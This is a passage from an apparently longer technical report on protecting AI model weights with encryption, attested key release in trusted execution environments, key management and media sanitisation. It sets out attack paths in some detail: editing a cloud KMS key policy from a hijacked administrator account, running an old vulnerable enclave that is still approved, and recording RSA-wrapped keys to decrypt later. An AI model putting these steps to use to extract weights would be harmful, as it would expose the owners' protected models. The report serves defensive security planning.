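| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is 4.9% for the short prompts and 2.8% for the long ones. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, but the figures in its own table range from 92.5% to 99%. An owner should probably plan capacity around the lower end.

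NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to the lower bandwidth of encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU, and to a delay that encryption adds each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work. The delay matters most for small pieces, which fits the smaller losses with long prompts. But it does not obviously explain why the losses with short prompts rose as simultaneous requests increased from 4 to 128, when the GPU should have been doing more work at a time.

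The comparison also favours confidential computing. NVIDIA had improved the inference software specifically for it, for instance by changing a slow copying step so that it no longer delayed the program that schedules requests. Both runs took place in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from using a virtual machine instead of running directly on the hardware. The model was about 400 GB, a fifth of the size of the 2 TB example. The results make a loss of a few per cent credible for this kind of server, but an owner would want its own measurements for a larger model.

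The benchmark measures steady inference but not model loading time, which can only be estimated. Naskar found that AES on an Intel laptop processor took 4.2 nanoseconds to produce the mask for 64 bytes. At that rate, a single core would need a little over two minutes for 2 TB, not counting the tag checks, and several cores could share the chunks. Sending the weights over the encrypted link to the GPUs could take longer, about 200 seconds at an assumed 10 GB per second. Attestation usually happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. A startup delay of several minutes hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it would matter for a service that starts and stops machines as demand changes.

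### How vendors have built it

#### NVIDIA's architecture for customers' machines

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers the case in which a developer's proprietary model runs on a customer's own hardware. It divides the work so that nobody who runs the hardware can read the model:

- The model provider encrypts the weights, supplies the contents of the virtual machine and writes the key-release policy. It gets no access to the customer's infrastructure or stored data.
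- The customer decides who may use the model, what data goes in and which logs to keep, without ever holding the model's keys.
- The platform operator runs the physical machine, its firmware and its network. It can switch the machine off or refuse to start the model, but it should not be able to read the weights.
- The key-release authority holds the list of approved measurements and releases keys to machines that match.

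The parties agree on signed software, measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules, without having to show each other all their source code. NVIDIA says high-security deployments may still call for a source review or an outside audit.

According to NVIDIA, this protects the weights against an administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory and against an attacker who copies the disk. It does not protect against vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels (clues such as timing or power use) or physical attack. The lack of protection against physical attack is a serious gap here because the customer has the server in its own building.

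#### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that adds TEE support to Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run programs across a cluster. It puts each group of containers (packaged programs) in its own small, hardware-protected virtual machine, so companies do not have to rewrite their applications. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture based on the project.

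Key release follows the steps above but involves more parties. A program in the virtual machine, the attestation agent, collects the CPU and GPU evidence and sends it to a key broker. The broker passes it to a separate attestation service, which compares it with a list of known-good measurements and may use NVIDIA's or Intel's verification service to check the hardware evidence. If everything matches, the agent receives a token and exchanges it for the key. Another program in the virtual machine then passes the key to the container that runs the model.

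The division lets the owner use one key broker for several kinds of hardware, but it also gives an attacker more targets. An attestation service that wrongly approves a machine is as damaging as a KMS with a bad policy, and an owner that relies on a vendor's verification service has to trust its results.

#### Red Hat's encrypted container images

Red Hat, an enterprise software company, is working with the open-source project Tinfoil on packaging weights as container images. Companies already have registries and tools for distributing such images, and could use them to distribute encrypted models. The developer encrypts and signs the image before publishing it, and the TEE decrypts it only after attestation.

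In this design, the developer uses attestation to check the TEE before releasing the key, and the user does the same before sending private data. Red Hat presents the project as exploratory work and does not promise a supported product.

#### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed an open standard for the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release, which includes a developer-preview specification, a Python software kit and 91 public tests. The model's developer approves the conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine whose attestation meets them. The evidence from the CPU, and from the GPU where required, must include the broker's single-use challenge and the public key for the reply.

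The developer can also withdraw access later. This presumably takes effect the next time a machine requests the key, since a running TEE that already has the key does not need to request it again.

One piece of evidence that the standard works is OPAQUE's report that it carried out the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is the company's account of its own trial. It is also unclear from Help Net Security's description whether any single machine supplied CPU and GPU evidence together, which a large model would need.

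The 91 public tests run without protected hardware, using made-up attestations and certificates and skipping the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The demonstration runs both the key broker and the model's side in one ordinary Python program with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests confirms that the software applies the protocol's rules correctly, for example by refusing a key when the measurements do not match. A developer still has to test the machine it plans to deploy on.

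### Frontier models on customers' machines

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a leading proprietary model sold this way. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that Gemini would run on customers' premises on Blackwell GPUs, with confidential computing protecting both the model and the customer's data. In May 2026, NVIDIA reported that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell PowerEdge XE9780 servers through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud in a customer's own datacentre. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* names the same servers and protection.

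In the second case, NVIDIA said that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, would bring its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems, with confidential computing protecting the weights. NVIDIA's product page also lists a smaller example, the speech-model developer Deepgram, which uses technology from the security company Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted on customers' premises.

Other developers have announced on-premises models without the same explicit claim. ServeTheHome, a trade publication, listed OpenAI, Mistral AI and Reflection among Dell's partners at the May event and noted that Anthropic was missing. The publication described the benefit as keeping the customer's data from the model's developer, which is a different aim from keeping the weights from the customer. An on-premises model is not necessarily encrypted, because its developer could protect the weights by contract alone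 or by operating the machines itself.

A product with "encrypted" in its name may not be designed to deliver encrypted weights. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs on a CPU's TEE and an attested NVIDIA GPU with an encrypted link between them. A developer would need this kind of hardware to receive encrypted weights, but Cohere uses it to keep customers' prompts and answers hidden from Cohere itself. The client checks the attestation before sending any data, whereas in weight delivery the model's owner checks it before releasing the key.

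Vendors' announcements are good evidence that the products exist and that someone is willing to sell a frontier model on these terms, but much weaker evidence that a determined customer could not extract the weights. None of the announcements amounts to an independent attempt to extract them.

### The owner's original file

After encryption, the unencrypted 2 TB original is still on the owner's storage, along with any surviving checkpoints. None of these systems deals with that original. NVIDIA's architecture starts when the model provider distributes an encrypted model, and OPAQUE's standard applies to weights that have left the developer's servers.

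Encryption may even have added to the plaintext on the owner's machine. The machine had to read the whole file to encrypt it, so parts of the weights may now be in its page cache, and the data key was in its memory. The KMS and the TEE cannot remove any of this because they do not control that machine.

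## Who controls the key and what the approved code can do

Attested key release protects the weights only if no single person can change the key-release policy and the approved programs don't leak the weights they decrypt, whether on purpose or through a bug. Anyone who could change the policy alone could approve a program of their own. If either condition fails, an attacker could take the weights without breaking the TEE.

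### Where the KMS runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for the KMS, which differ mainly in who ends up able to obtain the key.

| Placement | Who can obtain the key | What the owner must engineer | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS | The administrators of the owner's cloud account, and the provider | Little, since some of these services can already check attestations | An attacker takes over an administrator's account or the provider |
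| A KMS on the owner's machine | Whoever administers that machine | Key storage, attestation checks and a secure connection to the TEE | A faulty attestation check, an intercepted connection or a stolen password |
| A KMS inside the TEE that runs the model | Nobody, if the program is sound | The KMS, plus a way for the key to survive a restart | The TEE loses the key, and the weights become unreadable |

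The provider's own KMS is the most convenient place to keep the key. But the provider has physical and network access to the KMS and could bypass the policy, so keeping the key there suits an owner who trusts the provider but worries about outsiders.

Moving the KMS to the owner's machine transfers control of the policy from the cloud account's administrators to the administrators of the owner's KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", because their own list of risks includes anyone with permission to edit the policy.

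That new access can spread easily, as the prototype by Bartock and colleagues shows. Its key broker, which checks attestations and fetches keys from the KMS, reads its administrator's password from an unencrypted configuration file. The program that runs the model has the same password in its own configuration file, so anyone who can read either file can log in to the broker as administrator. Bartock and colleagues did this only to keep the demonstration simple, and they tell production users to delete the broker's file after setup.

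Cloud customers can also buy something close to the second placement. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a service that keeps the key on hardware the customer owns and operates. Microsoft advises customers to use it only when they have to, because it adds risk and overhead. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice, but the advice is consistent with the white paper's warning that a secure KMS is hard to build.

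### Editing the policy to get the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the weakness of the first placement with an owner who uses Amazon's cloud:

1. An attacker takes over the owner's administrator account, for instance with a stolen access token.
2. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the KMS key that protects them.
3. The attacker edits that key's policy to allow their own account to decrypt with it.
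4. The attacker sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, gets it back in plaintext and decrypts the weights on any computer.

The KMS works as designed, and no TEE is involved. A more careful attacker could instead add their own program's measurement to the approved list and run the program in a genuine TEE. The KMS would then log an ordinary attested release.

The obvious defence is to require a second person to approve every change. At SL3, RAND asks for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and calls it critical that nobody can bypass this by forcing a change through or editing files directly. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight. One added line in a key-release policy can give away the key,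 so the policy needs the same protection.

The KMS itself has to enforce the rule that two people approve a policy change. If only the company's review tool enforces it and a cloud administrator can still edit the policy in the provider's console, an attacker who steals that administrator's account can change the policy alone. An owner who builds a KMS could make it reject any new policy not signed by, for example, two of four named people. Their public keys would have to be part of the KMS's measured code, or an administrator could replace them.

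Running the KMS in a TEE does not solve this by itself. Azure Managed HSM is a KMS that runs in TEEs attached to hardware security modules (HSMs). According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, the design stops Microsoft's staff from reading a customer's keys. The customer's own administrators can still set the access policy. Microsoft separates the right to manage the service from the right to use its keys, which helps against a compromised account that has only the management right.

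A second policy under someone else's control can also help. In the prototype by Bartock and colleagues, the broker and the KMS each apply their own policy before a key is released. However, the KMS gives the key to the broker, which re-encrypts it for the TEE, so an administrator who can alter the broker's software could copy the key during a legitimate request. The second policy would be a stronger barrier if the KMS checked the attestation itself and encrypted the key directly for the TEE.

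### Why RAND's top levels point to a KMS inside the TEE

In both external placements, a key that can unlock the weights is held outside the TEE, which breaks RAND's condition that the key stay inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third placement.

That is the natural reading of RAND's wording, but it leaves one case open. If a KMS ran in its own TEE, the key would never be outside protected hardware, but it would not be in the TEE that decrypts the weights. An owner could reasonably argue that this meets the purpose of the condition, even though it does not meet the literal wording.

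The third placement also changes the order of provisioning. The owner connects to an attested TEE and sends the weights over the encrypted connection. The TEE then generates a data key, encrypts the weights with it and writes the ciphertext to ordinary storage, so the owner can no longer encrypt the file first and send the key later. If the rules for using the key are fixed in the measured program, administrators can't change them by editing a policy.

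Keeping the key is the hard part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some TEEs based on virtual machines have no persistent storage and no reproducible source of confidential random numbers, so after a restart the program can't read the old key from disk or generate it again. They suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that is always running, though this takes more engineering.

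### What happens when that TEE fails

If the key exists only in one TEE's memory, a power cut or a broken processor destroys it. The ciphertext survives, but nobody can decrypt it. An owner who has also destroyed every plaintext copy would have to train the model again.

Planned restarts are a problem too. RAND wants production systems at SL3 to install critical security updates within seven days. Many updates need a restart, so an owner cannot easily keep a TEE both running continuously and up to date.

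Sealing lets a program on some hardware keep its secrets across restarts. With Intel's SGX, a TEE technology that isolates a single program, the processor derives a sealing key from its own unique secret and the identity of whoever signed the program. The program encrypts its secrets with that key, saves them to disk and decrypts them when it restarts. But no other processor can derive the same key, so the saved file is useless if the processor breaks.

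#### Copying the key to other TEEs

The owner can keep the key in several TEEs at once. Microsoft does this in Managed HSM, which keeps each customer's keys in TEEs on three servers in different racks, without any employee handling them. The first TEE generates the secrets. The other two connect to it, the TEEs verify each other's attestations, and the first sends them the secrets over the encrypted connection. If a server fails, the service starts a replacement, which gets the secrets from a surviving TEE in the same way.

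This creates a new way to obtain the key, because the program now contains a function that sends it to another machine. The key's security therefore depends on which machines qualify to receive it. Microsoft's TEEs accept any program signed with the service's code-signing key. Someone who could misuse that signing key and reach the TEEs over the network could write a program that joins as a replacement, receives the secrets and prints them. Microsoft keeps the signing key in a central signing service and lets only the Managed HSM team use it.

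A stricter program would send the key only to TEEs with exactly the same measurement. But then the owner could never update the program, because a new version would have a different measurement and couldn't get the key from the old one. To allow updates, the old version needs a rule for which new versions may receive the key, such as requiring signatures from several named people. That rule is itself a key-release policy, and the owner has to guard it as carefully as the main one.

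Replication also fails if all the copies fail together, for example in a regional disaster or after a faulty update to every TEE. It seems to conflict with RAND's SL4 too, which forbids code that outputs the weights' encryption key. The key would travel only in encrypted form between approved TEEs, but RAND makes no exception for that.

#### Splitting a recovery key among people

In case every TEE is lost, the owner can encrypt a backup of the data key with a recovery key and split the recovery key among several people. In a 3-of-5 split, five people each hold one share, and reconstructing the recovery key requires any three shares.

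Shamir's Secret Sharing, the usual method, hides the secret in a curve. It takes three points to fix a parabola, so the program draws a random parabola whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret and gives each person one point on it. With small numbers, suppose the secret is 37 and the program picks 12 and 5 at random:

*f*(*x*) = 37 + 12*x* + 5*x*², keeping only the remainder after division by 101

The five shares are *f*(1) = 54, *f*(2) = 81, *f*(3) = 17, *f*(4) = 64 and *f*(5) = 20. If the first three people combine their shares, the formula for a parabola through their points gives the secret as 3 × 54 − 3 × 81 + 17 = −64, which is 37 after adding 101. If only the first two do, exactly one parabola passes through their points for each of the 101 possible secrets, so they learn nothing about the secret. The same is true of any other pair. A real key is a 256-bit number, but the arithmetic is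 the same.

Splitting the key protects against both theft and loss. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of having the share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three shares are stolen, which exposes the key, is then about 0.12% per year. The chance that at least three are lost, so that the key can't be recovered, is the same. If one person held the whole key, each chance would be 5%. The real risk with split shares is higher than 0.12% because the holders work for the same company and might fall for the same phishing campaign or keep their shares in the same building.

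Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* gives rules for making the holders more independent. Holders should have different roles in the organisation and keep their shares offline, in safes in different places. The customer should review the arrangement at least every quarter and whenever a holder leaves. Microsoft recommends requiring at least three people, although the example on the same page requires only two of four.

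Three holders who collude or are coerced can now obtain the key without touching the running system. Microsoft warns that an attacker with a compromised recovery file could set up their own instance of the service and decrypt the customer's data from key backups. The original KMS's log would contain no record of this. In Microsoft's design, the holders present their keys to a TEE. Combining the shares on a laptop instead would put the recovery key in ordinary memory.

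RAND's SL5 rules out this kind of recovery. Under its "irrecoverable key policy", RAND allows no system for retrieving a key that protects the weights, and accepts that losing the key means losing the data forever.

An owner could still get some redundancy within that rule by loading the weights into several TEEs during provisioning and letting each one generate its own key. No key would leave its TEE, and the model would survive as long as one TEE did. But once the plaintext was gone, the owner could not replace a failed TEE without letting a surviving one send out the weights in some form. RAND leaves open whether its SL5 devices should be able to copy weights to each other.

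### Limiting and recording the use of the key

A server needs the data key only while it loads the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the KMS offline and connect it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. If the owner starts servers once a week and loading takes ten minutes, the KMS is reachable about 0.1% of the time. Keeping the KMS offline does not work for a service that adds and removes servers all day. It also doesn't stop an attacker who has already changed the policy and is waiting for the next connection. Someone should therefore compare the policy with the approved version before connecting the KMS.

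Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want the KMS to log every decryption. An owner who knows when its servers start can match each decryption to a planned start and investigate the rest. In the Amazon example, the attacker's request would stand out because nobody had started a server. But that one request gives the attacker the data key, which they can use to decrypt the whole model elsewhere without creating another log entry. An alert a few minutes later helps the owner respond but does not prevent the theft. The log also needs protection from administrators. At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network.

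Rotation means replacing keys periodically. Replacing the wrapping key takes little compute, since the KMS only re-encrypts the short data key, but it doesn't stop an attacker who already has the data key. Replacing the data key requires decrypting and re-encrypting the entire model in a TEE, and the old key still decrypts any copies of the old ciphertext. Rotation therefore mostly limits how much one stolen key can decrypt. For the same reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key.

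### Withdrawing approval from old programs

The approved list gets longer with every update, and old entries are dangerous. Suppose version 3 of the decryption program has a bug that lets an attacker take control of it with a malformed request. The owner fixes the bug in version 4 but leaves version 3 on the list so that existing servers can restart. An attacker with a copy of version 3 runs it on genuine hardware. The attestation is valid, so the KMS releases the data key, and the attacker uses the bug to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

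The remedy is to remove version 3's measurement from the policy as soon as possible. Version 3 servers then can't restart, so the owner has to choose between an outage and a few more days of exposure while version 4 reaches every server. It is easier to decide how long the rollout may take in advance than during an incident.

Removing a measurement from the policy has no effect on a TEE that already has the key. The owner must shut those TEEs down and, if the bug might have exposed the data key, re-encrypt the model with a new one. A policy that approves a signer instead of a particular measurement should also set a minimum version, because otherwise it accepts every version the signer has released. TEE firmware needs a minimum version too, and Bartock and colleagues include up-to-date firmware among the conditions a key-release policy may set.

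If a KMS inside a TEE saves its approved list to the host's disk, the host can replace the file with last month's copy, which is correctly encrypted and still lists version 3. To detect the old file, the KMS needs something the host cannot roll back, such as a hardware counter or confirmation from other TEEs.

### Ciphertext stolen for later

A thief could store the encrypted weights and hope to attack them later with a quantum computer, against which some of the system's encryption would be much weaker than the rest.

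Microsoft's *About keys* describes 256-bit AES keys as quantum-resistant, but the delivery of a data key of that length can still be vulnerable to a quantum computer. In the prototype by Bartock and colleagues, RSA encryption protects the reply that carries the key, and the host can record that reply as it passes. A large enough quantum computer could work out the RSA private key from the public one and decrypt the recorded reply to recover the data key. The attacker could then decrypt the stolen weights.

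Post-quantum key exchange closes this gap by replacing RSA with a method that quantum computers are not known to break, such as ML-KEM, which the US government standardised in 2024. An owner has to adopt it before first releasing the key, because a later upgrade can't protect a reply that somebody has already recorded. The recovery file also needs post-quantum protection. Microsoft's customers protect theirs with RSA keys, so a thief could store the file and decrypt it later if quantum computers become able to break RSA.

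This is only a partial answer, because it doesn't help if someone breaks into the KMS next year or if three people holding shares of the recovery key cooperate with the thief. For a model that will be outdated within a few years, a later break-in seems a more realistic danger than quantum computers. Quantum computers matter more for weights that would remain dangerous for decades.

### What the approved program can do

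A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved list included the measurement of a program that published the weights on the internet, the KMS would release the key to that program. The owner has to establish by other means that the program is safe.

#### Auditing the source code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone who relies on the program be able to read its source code, either because the model owner and the service provider share it or because it is public. Publishing it poses little risk to the owner, since the program should contain no secrets. It should also be generic, so that one audited version can load many models and rarely needs to change.

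An auditor has to look for more than a line that copies the weights to a file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which someone could call repeatedly until they had all the weights. Code can also leak the weights if it runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) the user supplies and returns the result. A model file that contains its own code poses a similar risk, because the measurement of the loader does not cover code that arrives later with the model.

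#### Checking that the program matches its source

The audit is useful only if the program in the TEE was built from the audited code. An attacker who controls the machine that builds the image from source, or the people who run the build, could add a back door that no auditor would see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the service provider builds the image, the owner of the weights cannot be sure that the image doesn't reveal them.

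With a reproducible build, the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical image. One party publishes the image, and the others build it independently and compare hashes. A mismatch means at least one build is wrong. Every step must be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging it for the TEE, because a single embedded timestamp would change the hash. Where this is impossible, specialists can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, but this is slower and less certain.

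If all the parties download the same tampered compiler, they will build the same tampered image, and their matching hashes will not reveal the back door. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that build tools for SGX programs came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced them.

#### Keeping the image small

Every library in the image can read the decrypted weights or help an attacker reach them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries the program needs, and auditing each one. Software that handles outside data deserves particular attention because the host carries all the TEE's traffic. The host can pose as a server and send malformed replies to the program's KMS client or to the code that looks up network addresses.

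This advice is hard to follow for a large model, which normally runs on big general-purpose libraries. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review because of their many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take very significant effort. It cites an incident in which attackers replaced a component of a pre-release version of PyTorch, one of the most widely used of these libraries, and extracted data from the affected machines. A signed image with a correct measurement could have contained the malicious component.

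#### Debug mode and outbound traffic

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a key-release policy allows weights to be decrypted for a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can probably get them decrypted outside a TEE as well.

The program should be able to contact only the services it needs, such as the KMS and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a file lists the permitted destinations, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it may be too permissive or out of date after an update. The proxy that applies the list runs on the host, so it can stop a hijacked program from contacting an outside server only if the attacker doesn't also control the host. The program therefore has to verify the identity of each service itself and encrypt everything it sends.

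At SL4, RAND adds a limit that does not depend on the program. Hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, caps the total output of the protected machines at a small share of the weights' size per year, for example 5%. For the trillion-parameter model at four bits per weight (0.5 TB), the cap would be 25 GB a year, or about 800 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, everyone using those machines would share about 200 tokens a second. A commercial service would soon exceed that, so its owner would have to raise the cap or spread users over many separately limited machines. Either choice gives a thief more output to work with. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

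## Destroying the unencrypted copies and showing that they are gone

An owner should confirm that the encrypted copy works before destroying the unencrypted ones. If the encrypted copy then turns out to be unreadable, the owner has permanently lost its model. Missing an unencrypted copy can also do permanent harm, because a thief may find it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give no procedure for destroying the copies, so an owner has to put one together from general guidance on erasing data.

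### The order of operations

Suppose the owner of the 1-trillion-parameter model has the finished 2 TB file and ten full checkpoints, which take up another 140 TB. A safe order would be:

1. Stop every job that writes the weights. The owner ends training and conversion jobs, switches off snapshots and backups for the directories involved, and closes the inventory of copies. It then computes a hash of the finished file.
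2. Encrypt the finished file and move the ciphertext to separate storage.
3. Test the ciphertext in a TEE. The TEE obtains the data key through the normal key release, decrypts the file and compares its hash with the one from step 1. It then runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and compares the answers with ones the owner recorded earlier.
4. Confirm that the key can be recovered. The people who hold the recovery shares restore the key in a second TEE, which uses it to decrypt the file.
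5. Destroy every copy in the inventory, using a method that suits the medium it is on.
6. Complete the record of what the owner destroyed, how, when and in whose presence.

If the owner skips step 1, a nightly backup may start after the inventory closes and make a plaintext copy that nobody knows to destroy. A late conversion job could also change the finished file after encryption, leaving the owner with an encrypted copy of the wrong version.

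The two tests in step 3 catch different faults. A matching hash shows that the decrypted file is identical to the one the owner hashed, but the hash will also match if that file was already damaged. Running the model would probably reveal serious damage but could easily miss a small fault, such as one corrupted 64 MiB chunk, which holds about 0.003% of the weights. Running these tests on an ordinary server would create another plaintext copy and would not show whether the key-release policy accepts the program that will run the model in production.

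Step 4 has to come before step 5 because the test in step 3 shows only that the KMS worked that day. If the KMS fails a month later and the recovery shares are wrong, the owner loses the model. At SL5, where RAND allows no key recovery, the owner would instead check that several TEEs can each run the model with their own key.

Staff have to collect some of the evidence for step 6 during step 5. For example, they have to record a drive's serial number before they melt it.

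The owner also has to keep the data key for the finished model, which must survive, separate from the key that encrypts the training storage, which the owner may want to destroy. Destroying the storage key also makes any copy of the finished ciphertext still on that storage unrecoverable. Moving the ciphertext in step 2 prevents this loss.

### Deleting and overwriting files

Current US guidance on erasing data comes from Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. It is the second revision of a publication by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released a draft in July 2025 and the final version in September. In the draft, they define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and divide the methods into three groups:

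- Clearing uses a drive's ordinary write commands, or a factory reset. It protects against someone who tries to read the data through the drive's normal interface.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but may leave the drive usable.
- Destroying gives the same protection and leaves the drive unable to store data.

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that nation-states have those laboratory techniques. An owner that is worried about state-backed theft should therefore purge or destroy.

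Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the file system. The data stays on the drive until the system reuses the space. On a magnetic hard drive, overwriting the file first helps because the new data normally replaces the old in the same place.

It works much less well on solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory. A flash chip can write to a small unit called a page, but it can erase only a whole block, typically 64 to 256 pages. To change a page, the drive's controller therefore writes the new version elsewhere and updates an internal map. The old version remains in the chip until the controller erases its block, and ordinary read commands cannot reach it.

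In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data remains on flash drives after erasure. They filled drives with recognisable 88-byte patterns, applied an erasure method, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly. The reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200.

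In one test, the researchers wrote 1,000 small files to an SSD and found up to 16 old copies of some files on the drive's chips. In another, they filled a drive with 1 GB files, erased each file with a different method and looked for what was left. They repeated this test three times with the methods in different orders, since one method could overwrite data that another had missed. The table shows some of the results.

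| Method | Data recovered from SSDs | Data recovered from a USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann's 35-pass overwrite | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| US Department of Defense, 7 passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X secure trash | 67.0% | 9.8% |

Every method of overwriting a file on an SSD left at least 4% of the file in its worst run. Overwriting a drive's free space 100 times didn't help much, and left 79% to 87% of the deleted data on one SSD.

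A model won't run with only 4% of its weights, but remnants of many copies can together cover much more. The owner in the example has ten checkpoints, each containing the weights twice. If a random 4% of each copy survived, an attacker would find at least one value for 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%, of the weights. Those values would come from different points in training, and the attacker would have to work out where each fragment belonged. Still, an owner with hundreds of checkpoints can't assume that small remnants are useless.

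The study is 15 years old, so its percentages may not apply to today's datacentre drives. The problem remains, though, because flash controllers still move data and keep spare capacity. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that wiping flash drives with methods designed for hard drives may expose data. They also advise against the old practice of overwriting a hard drive many times, and recommend purging or destroying it instead.

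### Built-in erase commands

Many drives have a command that makes the controller erase everything, including the areas that ordinary commands cannot reach. This works better for SSDs because the controller tracks where all the data is. However, the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly.

Tests by Wei and colleagues show why erasure should be checked. Of their 12 drives, eight reported that they supported the standard erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not verify the result. Of the other seven, only four erased the data reliably. Two erased it only under certain conditions, but reported the failure when it did not work. The last reported success although all the data was still there, and a computer could still open its file system.

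Wei and colleagues concluded that someone must test each implementation before trusting it. Chandramouli and Hibbard are less demanding in the draft. They distinguish verification, which checks that the erase operation finished properly, from validation, which decides whether the data is really gone. For verification, they accept a tool's completion status and error reports, and consider it unnecessary to sample a drive's contents unless the organisation requires it. That seems reasonable for an office laptop but would be too little for model weights, since the drive that falsely reported success might have passed a status check.

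An owner of model weights should check the status report by filling a spare drive with test data, erasing it and reading its chips. The failures that Wei and colleagues found were firmware faults, which would probably affect every drive of the same model and firmware version. Testing one or two drives of each model and version would catch most such faults, but not a defect limited to one of the untested drives.

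Revision 2 contains few technical instructions for these commands. For every technique except cryptographic erasure, it replaces the details with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency or another standard the organisation has approved (NIST, 2025). IEEE 2883 is an international standard for erasing storage. SNIA (2022), a storage industry association, says it gives techniques for each type of medium and interface.

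Erase commands usually apply to a whole drive, so they also destroy any other data stored with the weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard still prefer erasing the whole drive where possible, because data may have spilled into areas that a partial erase misses. Wei and colleagues proposed changing the controller to destroy the old version of a single page by turning all its remaining 1s into 0s. This caused no errors in chips that store one bit per cell. In denser chips, it always corrupted one other page, and in some of them it soon caused errors elsewhere in the block. An owner can avoid having to erase only part of a drive by keeping weights on dedicated drives from the start of training.

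### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure destroys the encryption key instead of the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard say it typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. Overwriting 140 TB at 2 GB per second would take over 19 hours. Destroying the key also makes encrypted copies that the owner cannot access, such as a replica in another building, unreadable. For cloud storage, where customers have no access to the physical drives, Chandramouli and Hibbard think cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge data.

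Cryptographic erasure has two strict conditions. The first is that the data was encrypted before it was written to the drive. Suppose the training software saves the finished model as an ordinary 2 TB file, and an engineer then encrypts it. The encryption program writes the ciphertext to new blocks and deletes the original file, but the original blocks still contain readable weights. Destroying the key makes the ciphertext unreadable but doesn't affect those blocks. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore rule out cryptographic erasure if sensitive data was stored before encryption was switched on, unless the drive was sanitised in between. They also rule it out if nobody knows whether sensitive data was stored that way.

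Self-encrypting drives make this condition easier to meet, because they encrypt everything and the user cannot turn the encryption off. But the drive manages the key, so the owner again depends on the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues pointed out that taking such a drive apart cannot show whether it destroyed the key. They described a hybrid method, SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key, erases every block, and then stops in a state where an inspector can check the blocks.

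The other condition is that every copy of the data depends on the destroyed key. Suppose the owner encrypts its checkpoint storage with one key, and a test machine reads a checkpoint and saves it to a local drive encrypted with a different key. Destroying the storage key does not affect the copy on the test machine or any weights in an unencrypted swap file or crash dump.

The owner must also destroy every copy of the key. If the storage uses envelope encryption, destroying the wrapping key is enough only if no plaintext copy of the data key survives. Each machine that opened the storage probably still has a key in memory, and an administrator may have put a backup in a safe. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure where backup or escrowed keys exist, unless the organisation is highly confident about how it stored and managed them. This advice matters for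 an owner that uses an external KMS, and NIST reports that Revision 2 clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

An owner could encrypt each checkpoint with its own key, and encrypt all local scratch space and swap, but would have to set this up before the first save. Destroying one key would then erase that checkpoint and its replicas, snapshots and backups, while leaving other checkpoints readable.

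Until the owner destroys the key, storage encryption does little against an attacker with access to a running training machine. The machine decrypts files automatically for any authorised program, so the attacker can still read the copy as plaintext.

### Physical destruction

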